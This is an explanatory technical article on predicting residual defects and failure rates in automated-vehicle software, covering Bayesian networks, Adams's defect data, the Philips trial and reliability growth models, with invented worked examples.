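# Predicting residual defects in autonomous-vehicle software with Bayesian networks: what earlier releases and planted defects can tell

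## Deciding what to predict: defects, failures and failure rates

Residual defects are the flaws that remain in software when testing and repair stop. Every large program has some, including the software that drives an automated vehicle. Before putting it on public roads, its developers would like to know how many defects remain. Nobody can count them directly, since engineers can repair any defect they identify. So developers estimate the number from what testing found, how much testing they did, and the history of earlier versions.

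One way to make the estimate is with a Bayesian network, which links uncertain quantities, such as testing effort and the number of defects in the code, and updates its estimate of each as evidence about the others comes in. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, argued for such networks after concluding that the size and complexity of code cannot predict defects accurately on their own. Anyone building a network must first decide what it should predict, because the number of defects left is a poor guide to how dangerous the software is.

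### Defects, failures and rates

A defect is a flaw in software that can cause wrong behaviour. A failure is an occasion when the system behaves wrongly. If a vehicle's route-planning code mishandles roundabouts with two cyclists in them, that is one defect, but in a year it might cause forty failures in one city and none in another. Many authors call a defect a "fault", "error" or "bug", and Fenton and Neil use "failure" for a defect that is discovered in operation, so it helps to check what an author is counting before using the numbers.

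A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, such as an hour, a mile or a demand (an occasion on which the system has to act). Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, cite a requirement of one catastrophic failure per billion hours for airliner flight control, and one of one failure per ten thousand demands for some nuclear protection systems. Comparing these figures requires knowing how often the protection system has to act. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that incident counts are not rates unless somebody has recorded the exposure behind them, and that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, stated operating conditions, and evidence.

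Software does not wear out, and a program that fails on some exact input will fail on it every time until someone repairs the defect. Its failures can still be described by a rate because, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, the uncertainty lies in the inputs. Nobody knows which situations will come up next, or which of them will trigger an undiscovered defect. A failure rate therefore describes the software together with its operational profile, meaning how often each kind of situation occurs in actual use. Moving a vehicle from a dry suburb to a snowy city centre changes the rate, even if the code stays the same.

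### Why a count of defects does not measure danger

If all defects caused failures equally often, halving their number would halve the failure rate. The best-known evidence that they do not comes from Edward Adams of IBM, who published *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* in 1984. Adams worked from the design errors that IBM's customers reported between 1975 and 1980, as Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, recounts, and estimated how often each would trouble a typical user. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, give the results for nine major products, sorted into eight classes. These are the averages:

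| Mean time between failures from one defect, for one user | Share of defects | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The last column follows from the other two, because the number of failures a class causes is proportional to its share of defects divided by its mean time between failures. The two classes with the longest mean times between failures contain 61.6% of the defects but cause 2.9% of the failures, while the two with the shortest contain 1.4% of the defects and cause 53.7% of the failures. In *Cleanroom Software Engineering*, Mills, Dyer and Linger (1987) concluded from Adams's data that a team could remove more than 60% of the errors and lower the failure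 rate by less than 3%.

The same point in symbols: if N defects remain and defect i causes failures at rate λᵢ, then, provided the defects do not interfere with one another, the software fails at the rate

Λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N.

N gives the number of terms in the sum but not their size. A hundred defects from the 5,000-year class together cause one failure every fifty years. A single defect from the 1.58-year class causes one every nineteen months, so a release with only that defect fails about thirty times as often as a release with the hundred.

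The figures have not always been quoted accurately. Littlewood (2005), in *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems*, puts more than 60% of the defects in the 5,000-year class, but in Cobb and Mills's table that class holds a third, and the total passes 60% only with the 1,580-year class added. In Ladkin's account, which agrees with the table, a third of the reports concerned defects that would cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months (5,000 years) of operation.

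In Adams's data on IBM mainframe software from the 1970s, the proportions barely vary across the nine products (the 5,000-year class runs from 31.2% to 34.3%), which suggests that the pattern was not peculiar to one program. However, Adams inferred the rates with a statistical model, which may account for some of that consistency. The data also leave out defects that no customer encountered, so the true share of very rare ones was probably higher. A vehicle's software need not share these percentages, but its defects may also differ in failure rate by a factor of thousands. If they do, any method that treats them as interchangeable will give wrong results.

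Rare defects can still cause harm. The times in the table are for one user, so ten thousand machines in constant use would together encounter a given 5,000-year defect about twice a year. The same reasoning applies to a fleet of vehicles. Adams's classes also did not account for severity. A failure that garbles a printout and one that hides a pedestrian count the same in a failure rate unless the rate's definition separates them.

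Defect counts from testing can also mislead. Fenton and Neil report on two releases of a large commercial system with many hundreds of modules. Almost all the defects found in testing before release were in modules that later showed almost none in operation. They think the likely explanation is testing effort, since modules with many known defects may have been tested more thoroughly than modules with few. They could not confirm this because they had no record of testing effort for that system. If they are right, a developer who takes a high count as a sign of bad code may be distrusting the more reliable modules.

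### What the software of an automated vehicle does

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a typical cycle of tasks that an automated vehicle repeats as it drives. Perception uses data from cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), satellite positioning and maps to locate lanes, traffic lights and other road users. Prediction estimates what those road users will do next. Planning proposes a path and a speed, and control turns the proposal into commands for the steering, motor and brakes. A separate monitoring channel runs alongside these tasks and checks the proposals. It can approve them, reject them, or switch to a simpler fallback that puts the vehicle in a low-risk state.

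Perception is nearly always a learned component, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Prediction is usually learned too, while control and the fallback are mostly hand-written. Planning can be either, and some developers train a single network to do most of the chain. When a hand-written planner fails, an engineer can usually trace the failure to particular lines, change them, and log one defect, but defects in a neural network can't be counted this way.

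A failure rate needs a definition of failure because failures can differ in severity. Salako and Muhammad work through a hypothetical log of 50,000 decisions by a monitor that must either allow a manoeuvre or intervene. The log contains two false alarms and two missed hazards, which gives an overall failure rate of 8 per 100,000 decisions. However, a false alarm might mean braking on an empty road, while a missed hazard might mean not braking for a lorry. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor could not tell the minor failures from the potentially fatal ones.

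Safety standards make a related distinction between hazards caused by malfunctions and hazards that arise without one. ISO 26262, the functional-safety series in ISO's *Road vehicles* standards, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, and Salako and Muhammad call it "fault-oriented". But a vehicle can work exactly as its designers intended and still be dangerous, for instance because its cameras cannot pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards of that kind, which result from incomplete specifications or inadequate performance. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), tailors and extends the other two standards for components that use AI, mainly machine learning. It covers inadequate outputs as well as systematic errors and random hardware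 errors, and ISO has listed it for revision since February 2026. Only ISO 26262 focuses on malfunctions, so an estimate of residual defects is relevant mainly to that standard and leaves out much of the risk covered by the other two.

### Prior, likelihood, posterior

Bayesian reasoning starts from a prior, the probabilities someone assigns to a set of possibilities before seeing a piece of evidence. The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if a given possibility were true. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood for each possibility, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one, gives the posterior, the probabilities to hold after seeing the evidence.

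In an invented example, a module has either many defects or few, and an engineer gives each possibility a prior of 50%. Thorough testing finds only a handful. A count that low has a 90% chance if the module has few defects and a 10% chance if it has many. Multiplying these by the priors gives 0.45 for "few" and 0.05 for "many", so the posterior probability of "many" is 0.05 / 0.50, or 10%. A more pessimistic engineer who starts at 90% for "many" gets 0.09 for both, and a posterior of 50%. The engineers reach different conclusions from the same test result because their priors differ, so much of the work is finding a prior that somebody can defend.

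When the required failure rate is extremely low, confidence that software meets it depends almost entirely on the prior. According to Ladkin's summary of a 1993 result by Littlewood and Strigini, an assessor can be confident through testing that software fails less than once in a million hours only if they had that confidence before testing began. For more ordinary cases, Littlewood's talk gives the rule of thumb that software tested for some number of hours without a failure has only about an even chance of running that long again without one.

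A Bayesian network does this arithmetic for many quantities together. Each quantity is a node in a graph, with arrows to the quantities it influences, and each node has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Suppose we add a node for testing effort to the invented module, that thorough and light testing are equally likely, and that light testing of a module with many defects yields a low count 70% of the time. If the engineer with the even prior doesn't know how hard the team tested, a low count leaves a 31% chance of many defects. Learning that the testing was light raises that chance to 44%, and learning that it was thorough lowers it to 10%, as in the simple calculation. A network can therefore represent Fenton and Neil's proposed explanation for their puzzling modules, which a plain correlation between defects found and defects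 left cannot.

Littlewood sketches a network with six nodes: initial defects, defects found, defects delivered, the probability that the system fails on a demand, failures in test, and failures in operation. The defect count is an intermediate step in estimating the failure probability. Littlewood warns that people are very bad at stating their uncertainty as probabilities, and recommends trusting simple networks more than complex ones.

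### An invented program with a decision to make

The running example is an invented vehicle program. Its release 1 has a hand-written planner and a learned perception network. In 1,000 hours of testing, the team found 120 defects in the planner. Release 2 is now due, and the team must decide whether to release it, test it longer, or restrict where and when the vehicle may drive.

The 120 is a count of defects found, and dividing it by the 1,000 hours of testing gives 0.12 defects per hour. This is the average rate of discovery and does not directly measure how often the planner will fail once the team has repaired what it found. In 1,000 hours of ordinary use, a defect from the most frequent of Adams's classes has about a 7% chance of causing at least one failure, and a 5,000-year defect has a chance of about one in 44,000. Most of the 120 must therefore have caused failures far more often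 than any defect in Adams's table, unless the tests included a much higher share of difficult situations than ordinary driving does. The remaining defects are likely to cause failures less often, and the testing so far provides little evidence about them.

The team needs a different quantity to judge each option. To decide whether to release, it needs the rate of dangerous failures per hour under the operational profile that release 2 will meet. It needs the whole posterior for that rate, because the average can be acceptable even when there is a one-in-ten chance that the rate is intolerable. To decide whether to test longer, it needs to estimate how many of the remaining defects another few hundred hours would expose, which depends on how many there are and how readily each one causes a failure. Restricting use makes sense if the failures concentrate in situations that the vehicle can avoid,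 such as night driving or unprotected turns, so for that decision the team needs failure rates for each situation.

For the planner, the Bayesian network should therefore estimate the number of residual defects and use it to estimate a failure rate per hour. The defect count is worth including because the team has records relevant to it and because it indicates how much repair work may remain. The perception network needs its own failure rate, estimated by a different method.

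## Building the network that predicts residual defects

Fenton, Neil and colleagues (2006) built a network to help project managers decide when to stop testing, and it is a good design to start from. The network, presented in *Predicting software defects in varying development lifecycles using Bayesian nets*, follows defects in the order people create, find and repair them, and each arrow runs from a cause to an effect.

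### From size to residual defects

The first node is the size of the new functionality. Fenton and colleagues measure it in thousands of lines of code, adjusted for complexity, because most of the companies that tried the network had no better measure. Size influences the number of potential defects, which are the defects that this amount of work could produce. A poor specification raises that number. The next node is the probability that the developers avoid a potential defect. This probability and the number of potential defects determine how many defects go into the code.

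Testing then finds some of the inserted defects, according to the rule

Defects found ~ Binomial(defects inserted, detection probability).

The number of defects found follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, with one toss for each defect in the code and the detection probability as the chance of heads. Finding a defect doesn't remove it, so another node gives the probability that the team repairs a defect it has found. The last node, residual defects, is the number of defects inserted minus the number fixed, so it adds no further uncertainty.

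A hypothetical module of 10,000 lines might have 200 potential defects. If the developers avoid a quarter of them, 150 go into the code. Testing with a detection probability of 0.3 finds about 45, and if the team fixes 80% of those, about 114 remain. The network does this calculation with probability distributions instead of single numbers. Entering the number of defects found also updates the probabilities for everything that led up to it.

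One weakness of the binomial rule is that it gives every defect the same chance of turning up in testing. If defects differ in failure rate as widely as Adams's did, those that testing misses will tend to be the ones that rarely cause failures, and they will be hard to find in the next round too.

### Why the number found is not enough

Suppose a team finds and repairs 42 defects in another hypothetical module. The module might have started with 50 defects and been tested well, or started with 150 and been tested poorly.

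| | Good testing | Poor testing |
|---|---|---|
| Defects inserted | 50 | 150 |
| Detection probability | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Expected number found | 40 | 45 |
| Expected number left | 10 | 105 |

The expected numbers of defects found are so close in the two cases that the actual count does little to distinguish them. A count of exactly 42 has a probability of 11.7% in the first case and 6.3% in the second. An engineer who initially thought the cases equally likely should therefore give a 65% probability to good testing with 8 defects remaining, and 35% to the second case with 108 remaining. The average number remaining is about 43, which is far from the true number in either case, so anyone using the network needs to look at the whole distribution.

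The invented vehicle program has the same problem. Its team found 120 defects in the planner, which could be 80% of 150, leaving 30 undetected, or 30% of 400, leaving 280.

The most obvious evidence to add is about the testing itself. Suppose experienced staff do 80% of good testing and 20% of poor testing. Learning that the module's testers were experienced then raises the probability of good testing from 65% to 88%, and learning that they were not lowers it to 32%.

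A module's size is also evidence of how many defects were inserted in it, and is easy to measure. Fenton, Neil and Marquez, in *Using Bayesian Networks to Predict Software Defects and Reliability*, mention an organisation whose data suggested an average of 15 inserted defects per thousand lines. At that rate, 50 defects would be normal for a module of about 3,300 lines and 150 for one of 10,000.

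The team could also run a second round of new tests, of the same quality as the first. It would find about 6 of the 8 remaining defects if the testing is good, or about 32 of 108 if it is poor. This assumes that the remaining defects are as easy to find as the earlier ones were. If poor testing has already caught the easy ones and has only a 5% chance of finding each of the rest, the second round will find about 5 of the 108, and the team will wrongly conclude that few are left. Planting known defects measures the detection probability more directly.

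Fenton, Neil and Marquez work through an extreme case, in which testing finds no defects in a module that solves a complex problem. Their network gives inadequate testing as the most likely explanation, and predicts many defects in operation if customers then use the module heavily. When the quality of testing is set to "very high", the network instead infers that the module is probably free of defects and that good design is the likely reason.

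They also tell a story that shows why the amount of use needs its own node. A company tried to identify its best projects by picking those with the fewest customer-reported defects. Almost all of them turned out to be disasters. Customers had reported few defects because the software was so bad that nobody used it.

### Turning judgements into probabilities

Building the network requires choosing its arrows and filling in its tables. An algorithm can propose arrows from data, but experts may do better. Kirbas, Sarro and Williams (2026), in *BayesInsights*, built two networks from more than 2,000 survey responses by engineers at Bloomberg. The structures refined by eight in-house experts fitted the data better than those from two learning algorithms, on a score that penalises complexity. Those networks model software delivery and engineers' job satisfaction, so they provide no direct evidence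 about defects.

The tables are more work because they grow quickly. A node with five levels and three parents, each also with five levels, needs 625 probabilities, and few experts could supply them all consistently.

Fenton and colleagues use ranked nodes to avoid this. A ranked node has levels such as "very low", "low", "medium", "high" and "very high", which correspond to intervals on a scale from 0 to 1. The expert chooses a formula relating the node to its parents, and software generates the table from the formula.

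The network uses indicators for qualities that nobody can observe directly. For example, staff experience is an indicator of the quality of testing. The arrow runs from the quality to the indicator, so the expert is asked how sure they are that the staff are experienced if testing is good. The answer is expressed as a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve cut off at 0 and 1 and rescaled so that its total probability is one. The distribution is centred on the quality of testing, and a smaller variance makes the indicator stronger.

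In their example, staff experience has a variance of 0.2 and a well-defined testing process has a variance of 0.6. Suppose the true quality of testing is 0.9. Staff experience then has a 31% chance of falling in the top fifth of the scale and a 6% chance of falling in the bottom fifth. For a well-defined testing process, the chances are 24% and 14%. An indicator unrelated to quality would have a 20% chance of falling in each fifth, so a well-defined process is very weak evidence of testing quality. An expert who chooses variances without working out such figures may not realise how strong or weak the resulting evidence is.

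The method for filling in the tables can also change the answer. Perkusich, Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support*, compared ranked nodes with a weighted-sum method, in which experts give full probabilities for a few combinations of parents and an algorithm blends them to fill in the rest. They tried both methods on two networks at a Brazilian software laboratory, keeping the arrows, priors and evidence the same. The weighted-sum versions gave the result that experts expected in 13 of 15 scenarios, and the ranked-node versions in 8.

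The two methods ranked similar options highest, but their probabilities could be very different. For one interface design, the weighted-sum network gave a 77% chance of low value and the ranked-node network gave an 89% chance of high value. A sensible ranking therefore doesn't guarantee sensible probabilities, and the planner's network would need good probabilities because the team wants to calculate a failure rate from them. The result does not show that ranked nodes are worse for predicting defects, since the two networks compared here estimated the value of features and designs and were tested on their agreement with experts.

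Project records can replace some of the judgement. De Rosa and Liguori (2026), in *Will It Break in Production?*, trained classifiers to predict which defects in Python programs would escape testing. The probability that a defect escapes is one minus the detection probability. The most informative measurements included the age of the code, how much it had changed, how active its developers had been, and the size of classes and files. Their method is not a Bayesian network, but all of these measurements could serve as evidence in one.

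The classifiers caught 85–90% of the escaping defects but raised many false alarms. The dataset had been balanced to hold similar numbers of escaping and non-escaping defects. In most projects a much smaller share of defects escapes, so a score from such a classifier needs adjusting to the project's real escape rate before it goes into a probability table.

Even a correct table can give wrong answers if the software divides a numerical node into intervals that are too wide. Older tools required the builder to fix the intervals in advance. Fenton, Neil and Marquez give an example with 4,000 inserted defects and a detection probability of 0.71, which should leave 1,160 defects. A network with fixed intervals predicted 14,853, mainly because its top interval ran from 3,000 to infinity. Newer software, which splits the intervals where the approximation is worst and then recalculates, predicted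 1,160.

In another of their examples, testing finds 250 defects in a program of 100,000 lines. The network predicts that 1,250 remain, which is the 1,500 expected at 15 per thousand lines minus the 250 found. The test result has not changed the assumed number of inserted defects. If the developers insert only 5 per thousand lines, 250 remain and the estimate is five times too high.

### Linking one phase to the next

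Fenton and colleagues use a separate copy of the network for each phase of development and testing. The residual defects from one phase become the inherited defects of the next, and any newly inserted defects add to them. In their example, the first phase is mostly specification and adds 5,000 lines, leaving a median of 93 defects. The second adds 25,000 lines, and the median rises to 335. The third adds another 5,000 lines but is mostly testing and repair, so the median falls.

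The whole distribution passes from phase to phase, so uncertainty about the first phase carries over into the second. The only other quantity that carries over is the quality of the documentation. If the same people test in both phases and results from the second phase show that they miss a lot, the network cannot directly apply that to the first phase. A builder who expects this should add a node for the team's testing ability and connect it to both phases.

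The same kind of link can join one release to the next. The thesis *Modelling Software Reliability Using Hybrid Bayesian Networks* proposes a network that estimates the residual defects of consecutive releases before each release decision. In either case, someone has to set the initial number of inherited defects, and a bad value can make the predictions inaccurate, as Philips found.

### The Philips trial

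In 2004 and 2005, Philips tried the network on finished projects from its software centre in Bangalore. It considered 116 consumer electronics projects completed between 2001 and 2004 and chose 30. Each had to have reliable data, fall within the network's size range, have led to a commercial product, and have some of its key people available for interview. Philips also aimed for a variety of products and types of software. Staff answered a questionnaire about each project, and a second round of more detailed interviews improved the data. The network then predicted how many defects testing had found.

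In the first set of results, the line of best fit was

predicted = 0.56 × actual + 219, with R² = 0.88.

R² measures how closely the points follow the line, with 1 as a perfect fit. For the predictions to be right, the line must also have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. On this line, a project with 100 actual defects has a predicted count of about 276, and one with 2,000 has a predicted count of about 1,342.

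Fenton and colleagues traced much of the error to inherited defects. Many of the projects extended existing software, but nobody had entered a number for the defects already in it, so the network used a default distribution. This pushed predictions up for small projects and may have pushed them down for large ones. They added an initial phase to represent the existing code, and the fit became

predicted = 0.87 × actual + 91, with R² = 0.93.

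The predictions for the same two projects would now be about 178 and 1,826. This is a real improvement, particularly since a different Philips centre, with its own culture and methods, had developed the network. But the predictions for small projects are still much too high. Fenton and colleagues also made the correction after getting the first results and tested it on the same 30 projects, so the second fit is weaker evidence than a trial on new projects would have been. They discuss how to fit an ordinary regression to the data but don't report doing so, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy came simply from bigger projects having more defects.

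Hindsight may also have helped, because the people answering the questionnaire could have known how testing turned out. Someone who remembers hundreds of defects may rate the development process lower than they would have before testing.

The trial's most important limitation is that it compared predictions with the defects found in testing and did not measure how many were left. In the invented module, a network that assumed good testing would predict 40 defects found. If the testing was actually poor, it would find about 45, and the prediction would look excellent. But the network would estimate that 10 defects were left when the true number was about 105. To check that estimate, Philips would have needed to follow the products after release and record how much customers used them.

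### Barriers, human errors and other designs

Bloomfield and Guerra, in *Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments*, tried to predict the defects left in safety-critical software with a simpler "barrier model". Developers create defects at some rate per thousand lines when they write requirements, design the software and code it. Every later review or test is a barrier that catches a certain share of each type. For one type of defect, the number left per thousand lines is

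R × (1 − D₁) × (1 − D₂) × …,

where R is the rate of creation and each D is the share that a barrier catches. Adding up the types gives the total. Like a Bayesian network, the model uses probability distributions for these quantities, but Bloomfield and Guerra chose not to use a Bayesian network tool, because of the continuous distributions and the difficulty of validating the probability tables.

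They estimated the shares from the records of a project of about 1,500 lines. Code and design reviews caught at most about 30% of the defects that reached them, against 70–90% in most of the industry data. The project's shares are upper limits, because the calculation leaves out defects that nobody found. Requirements defects dominated the predicted total because the barriers against them were much weaker.

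They used figures from that project to predict about four residual defects in a second project at the same company, with a 50% chance that the number was between two and seven. Users found five. This is a closer test of predicting residual defects than the Philips trial, but it covers only one project, some of its data were doubtful, and more defects may have surfaced later.

Bloomfield and Guerra also varied the shares, which barely changed the total number of defects caught but greatly changed the number left. For example, if five barriers each catch half the defects that reach them, together they catch 97 out of 100 and leave 3. If each catches only 40%, they catch 92 and leave 8. The number caught falls by 5% while the number left more than doubles, so even a very accurate prediction of defects caught is a poor check on the number left.

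The barrier model can also convert a defect count into an upper limit on the expected failure rate. A defect that causes failures at rate λ has a probability of e^(−λT) of causing none in T hours of operation. If engineers repair each defect after its first failure, its expected contribution to the failure rate after T hours is λe^(−λT). This is largest when λ = 1/T, so each defect contributes at most 1/(eT), and N defects at release contribute at most N/(eT). For 1,000 hours of operation, 10 defects give a limit of one failure per 272 hours, and 105 give one per 26 hours. The limit holds however the failure rates vary between defects, but it can be very pessimistic, and it assumes perfect repair and an operational profile that doesn't change.

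In 2018, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a larger network, in *Developing a Bayesian Belief Network Model*, for the software that shuts down a reactor in an emergency. The network has five phases, from requirements to installation, and gives new and inherited defects separate detection probabilities, which partly answers the objection to treating all defects alike. It then multiplies the number of residual defects by an average failure probability per defect, derived from the operating history of similar systems.

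That history covers only 4,957 demands, with one failure. The 95th percentile of the resulting estimate for such software is about 2,500 times the 5th. The NRC describes the work as a test of feasibility and considers it inappropriate to base regulatory decisions on the results.

BAHAMAS, a method from Idaho National Laboratory, is designed for software with little or no test data. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2021) presented it in *A Bayesian and HRA-Aided Method for the Novel Reliability Analysis of Software*, which gives the method its name. HRA stands for human reliability analysis. According to the laboratory, the method traces software failures back to human errors in six stages of development. A case study in *Redundancy guided System theoretic Hazard* (2024) estimated these errors with THERP, a technique for predicting human error rates.

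BAHAMAS doesn't count defects. For each stage, it calculates the probability that a particular type of defect remains, such as a timing defect or an error in an algorithm. Idaho National Laboratory's *BAHAMAS Calculation* gives the formula as

P(type remains) = P(human error) × G × e^(−4 × TC × R).

G is the general probability of that defect type, TC is how fully the reviews cover the triggers that expose defects, and R is the average number of reviews per task. The values of G come from past defects. In Idaho National Laboratory's *Defect Types (ODC)*, 1,215 of the 2,292 defects found by code inspection were algorithm defects, so G is about 0.53 for that type.

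Because the constant is 4, one review with full coverage multiplies the probability by e^(−4), or 0.018, a reduction of 98%. The code and design reviews that Bloomfield and Guerra studied caught at most about 30% of the defects that reached them. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the gap is wide enough that anyone using BAHAMAS should check the constant against their own reviews.

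The final step is harder to defend for a vehicle because BAHAMAS assumes that any remaining defect will be activated. A defect that would cause a failure once in 5,000 years therefore counts as much as one that would cause a failure every week. The result can help compare development processes, but it isn't a failure rate per hour.

BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for cars and other safety-critical products, has also explored these networks. *Fault Tree Analysis with Bayesian Belief Networks for Safety-Critical Software* (Hobbs, 2010) applies one to part of the safety assessment of the company's Neutrino microkernel, the core of its operating system. *Using Bayesian Modelling to Predict Software Incidents* (Hobbs and Ahmed, 2021) reports early results from using networks to predict defects in embedded software.

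Hobbs and Ahmed argue that traditional methods such as fault trees work less well for systems that rely mainly on software, and perhaps worst when a vehicle is dangerous even though every component behaves as designed. They are right about that last case, but a defect count helps there only if it includes gaps in the specification.

### Networks that start from component failures

Some recent vehicle networks do not include defects. Dai and Kantarci (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, start with a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a collision, and convert it into a Bayesian network. Its inputs are failure rates for events such as misclassifying an object, responding late to an obstacle or losing the brakes. They cap the total rate at 100 failures per billion hours, a target that ISO 26262 sets for random hardware failures.

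They conclude that perception contributes most to the risk of collision, at 46.06 failures per billion hours. (They also give the figure as 40.06, but only 46.06 makes the subsystems add up to 100.) But they assigned the failure rates at random within the cap, so the result reflects the structure of the diagram. Eighteen of its events can cause a collision on their own, and eight of those belong to perception, so dividing the total equally among the eighteen would give perception 44% of it.

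The network's structure could still be useful to a team that has real failure rates to put into it. For a hand-written planner, those rates could come from a defect network, provided the team has evidence for both the number of residual defects and how often each is likely to cause a failure.

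## Estimating remaining defects from a release's failure record

The invented team found 120 defects in release 1's planner, which could mean good testing of a planner with 150 defects or poor testing of one with 400. The times of the discoveries help to distinguish these cases. If the planner started with 150 equally discoverable defects, discoveries would have slowed considerably as fewer defects remained, and about 83 of the 120 should have come in the first 500 of the 1,000 hours. If it started with 400, discoveries would have slowed much less, and only about 65 should have come in the first 500 hours.

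Reliability growth models apply this reasoning statistically. They use the times at which defects first caused failures, preferably measured in hours of running time, to extrapolate how failures become rarer as the team makes repairs. They suit the hand-written planner, whose defects an engineer can repair one at a time, but not the learned perception network.

### Models in which all defects are alike

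The Jelinski–Moranda model, published in 1972, was the first to come into wide use, according to Soyer (2010), in *Software Reliability*. It assumes that the program starts with N defects, that each causes failures at the same rate φ, and that the team repairs each one perfectly as soon as it causes a failure. Before the i-th failure, N − i + 1 defects remain, so the failure rate is

λᵢ = φ(N − i + 1).

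With N = 150 and φ = 0.0016 per hour, the rate starts at 0.24 failures per hour and drops by 0.0016 with every repair. After 120 repairs, 30 defects remain and the rate is 0.048 per hour.

The Goel–Okumoto model of 1979 gives the expected number of defects found by time t:

m(t) = a(1 − exp(−bt)).

Here a is the expected total number of defects, and b is the rate at which each one causes failures. A defect stays hidden for t hours with probability exp(−bt), so the expected number left is a·exp(−bt), and the failure rate is b times that. For release 1 of the invented program, a = 150 and b = 0.0016 per hour. After 1,000 hours, exp(−bt) is 0.202, so the model gives about 120 defects found, 30 left and a failure rate of 0.048 per hour. That is an average of one failure every 21 hours, if the driving is similar to that in the tests.

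The two models differ in their assumptions about N, the total number of defects. Soyer explains that Goel–Okumoto is Jelinski–Moranda with a Poisson prior on N. A Poisson distribution describes counts of independent events, and its standard deviation is the square root of its mean. If the team knew a and b exactly, the number of defects left would be Poisson with mean 30, with a 95% chance that between 20 and 41 remain.

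Under Goel–Okumoto's Poisson prior, with a and b fixed, the number of defects found doesn't change the number predicted to remain. If testing had found 135 defects instead of 120, the model would still predict 30 left, whereas Jelinski–Moranda with N = 150 would predict 15. One failure record can't show which model is right because, as Miller (1985) showed in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, both imply the same distribution of discovery times for a given number of discoveries. The choice therefore depends on the prior for N. If that prior is wider than the Poisson, finding more defects suggests that more are left.

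### Models in which defects differ

Adams's data make equal failure rates hard to believe. In a model that Littlewood published in 1981, each defect has its own rate, drawn from a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions for positive quantities. With shape α and a constant β in hours, the expected number found is

m(t) = N[1 − (β/(β + t))^α].

Frequent defects tend to show themselves first, so early repairs reduce the failure rate more than later ones.

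The Musa–Okumoto model of 1984 assumes that the failure rate falls exponentially with the number of defects found. If the rate starts at λ₀, then

λ(t) = λ₀·exp(−θm(t)) and m(t) = ln(1 + λ₀θt)/θ.

The logarithm grows ever more slowly but never levels off, so this model has no finite total. Miller showed that it corresponds to infinitely many defects, which get ever rarer. The software needn't actually contain infinitely many, since an infinite number can be a convenient approximation to a large finite one.

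The Littlewood–Verrall model of 1973 describes the program's failure rate without modelling individual defects. It treats the rate before the i-th failure as a random quantity with mean α/ψ(i), where ψ(i) increases with i, for example as β₀ + β₁i. The rate tends to fall, but any single repair can make the program worse. The probability of running for t hours before the i-th failure is [ψ(i)/(ψ(i) + t)]^α.

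Only Jelinski–Moranda, Goel–Okumoto and Littlewood's 1981 model can therefore estimate how many defects are left. Littlewood–Verrall and Musa–Okumoto can supply a failure rate to a Bayesian network, but not a defect count.

### How one record can support very different totals

The table compares three models of release 1. Each starts at 0.24 failures per hour and predicts 120 defects found in the first 1,000 hours. Littlewood's model has N = 240, α = 1 and β = 1,000 hours, and Musa–Okumoto has θ = 0.0105.

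| | Goel–Okumoto | Littlewood | Musa–Okumoto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by 500 hours | 83 | 80 | 78 |
| Found by 1,000 hours | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Left at 1,000 hours | 30 | 120 | no finite number |
| Failure rate at 1,000 hours | 0.048 per hour | 0.060 per hour | 0.068 per hour |
| Found in the next 1,000 hours | 24 | 40 | 52 |

The number of defects found by 500 hours would typically vary by about five through chance alone, so the record is hardly enough to distinguish these models. Yet Littlewood's model gives an estimate of remaining defects four times as high as Goel–Okumoto's. The estimated failure rates are much closer, because the extra defects in Littlewood's model are mostly ones that rarely cause failures. Another 1,000 hours of testing would help to distinguish the models, but the team has to decide before it has those results.

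Suppose failures follow Littlewood's model, but the team fits the Goel–Okumoto model to the failure record that Littlewood's model predicts. The fitted model would estimate 39 remaining defects when the true number is 120. It would put the current failure rate at 0.055 per hour, only 9% below the true 0.060. Anyone using a growth model should therefore trust its estimate of the current failure rate more than its defect count.

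Miller found that the same difficulty arises in general. Littlewood's model approaches the Musa–Okumoto model as α approaches zero, so data from a limited period cannot clearly distinguish a finite number of defects from an infinite one. A model that assumes infinitely many defects can even fit data generated by a finite number better than the true model does.

### Why the estimated total jumps about

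The instability remains even if every defect has the same failure rate. The usual way to fit Jelinski–Moranda is maximum likelihood, which picks the values of N and φ that make the observed record most probable. Sometimes no finite N does this, because the probability keeps rising as N increases.

Littlewood and Verrall (1981), in *Likelihood Function of a Debugging Model for Computer Software Reliability*, traced many of the Jelinski-Moranda model's nonsensical results to records in which reliability was getting worse. Littlewood and Sofer, in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, give the exact condition. The estimate of N, the initial number of faults, is infinite if a least-squares line fitted to the gaps between failures, in order, is flat or slopes down, meaning that the gaps aren't lengthening.

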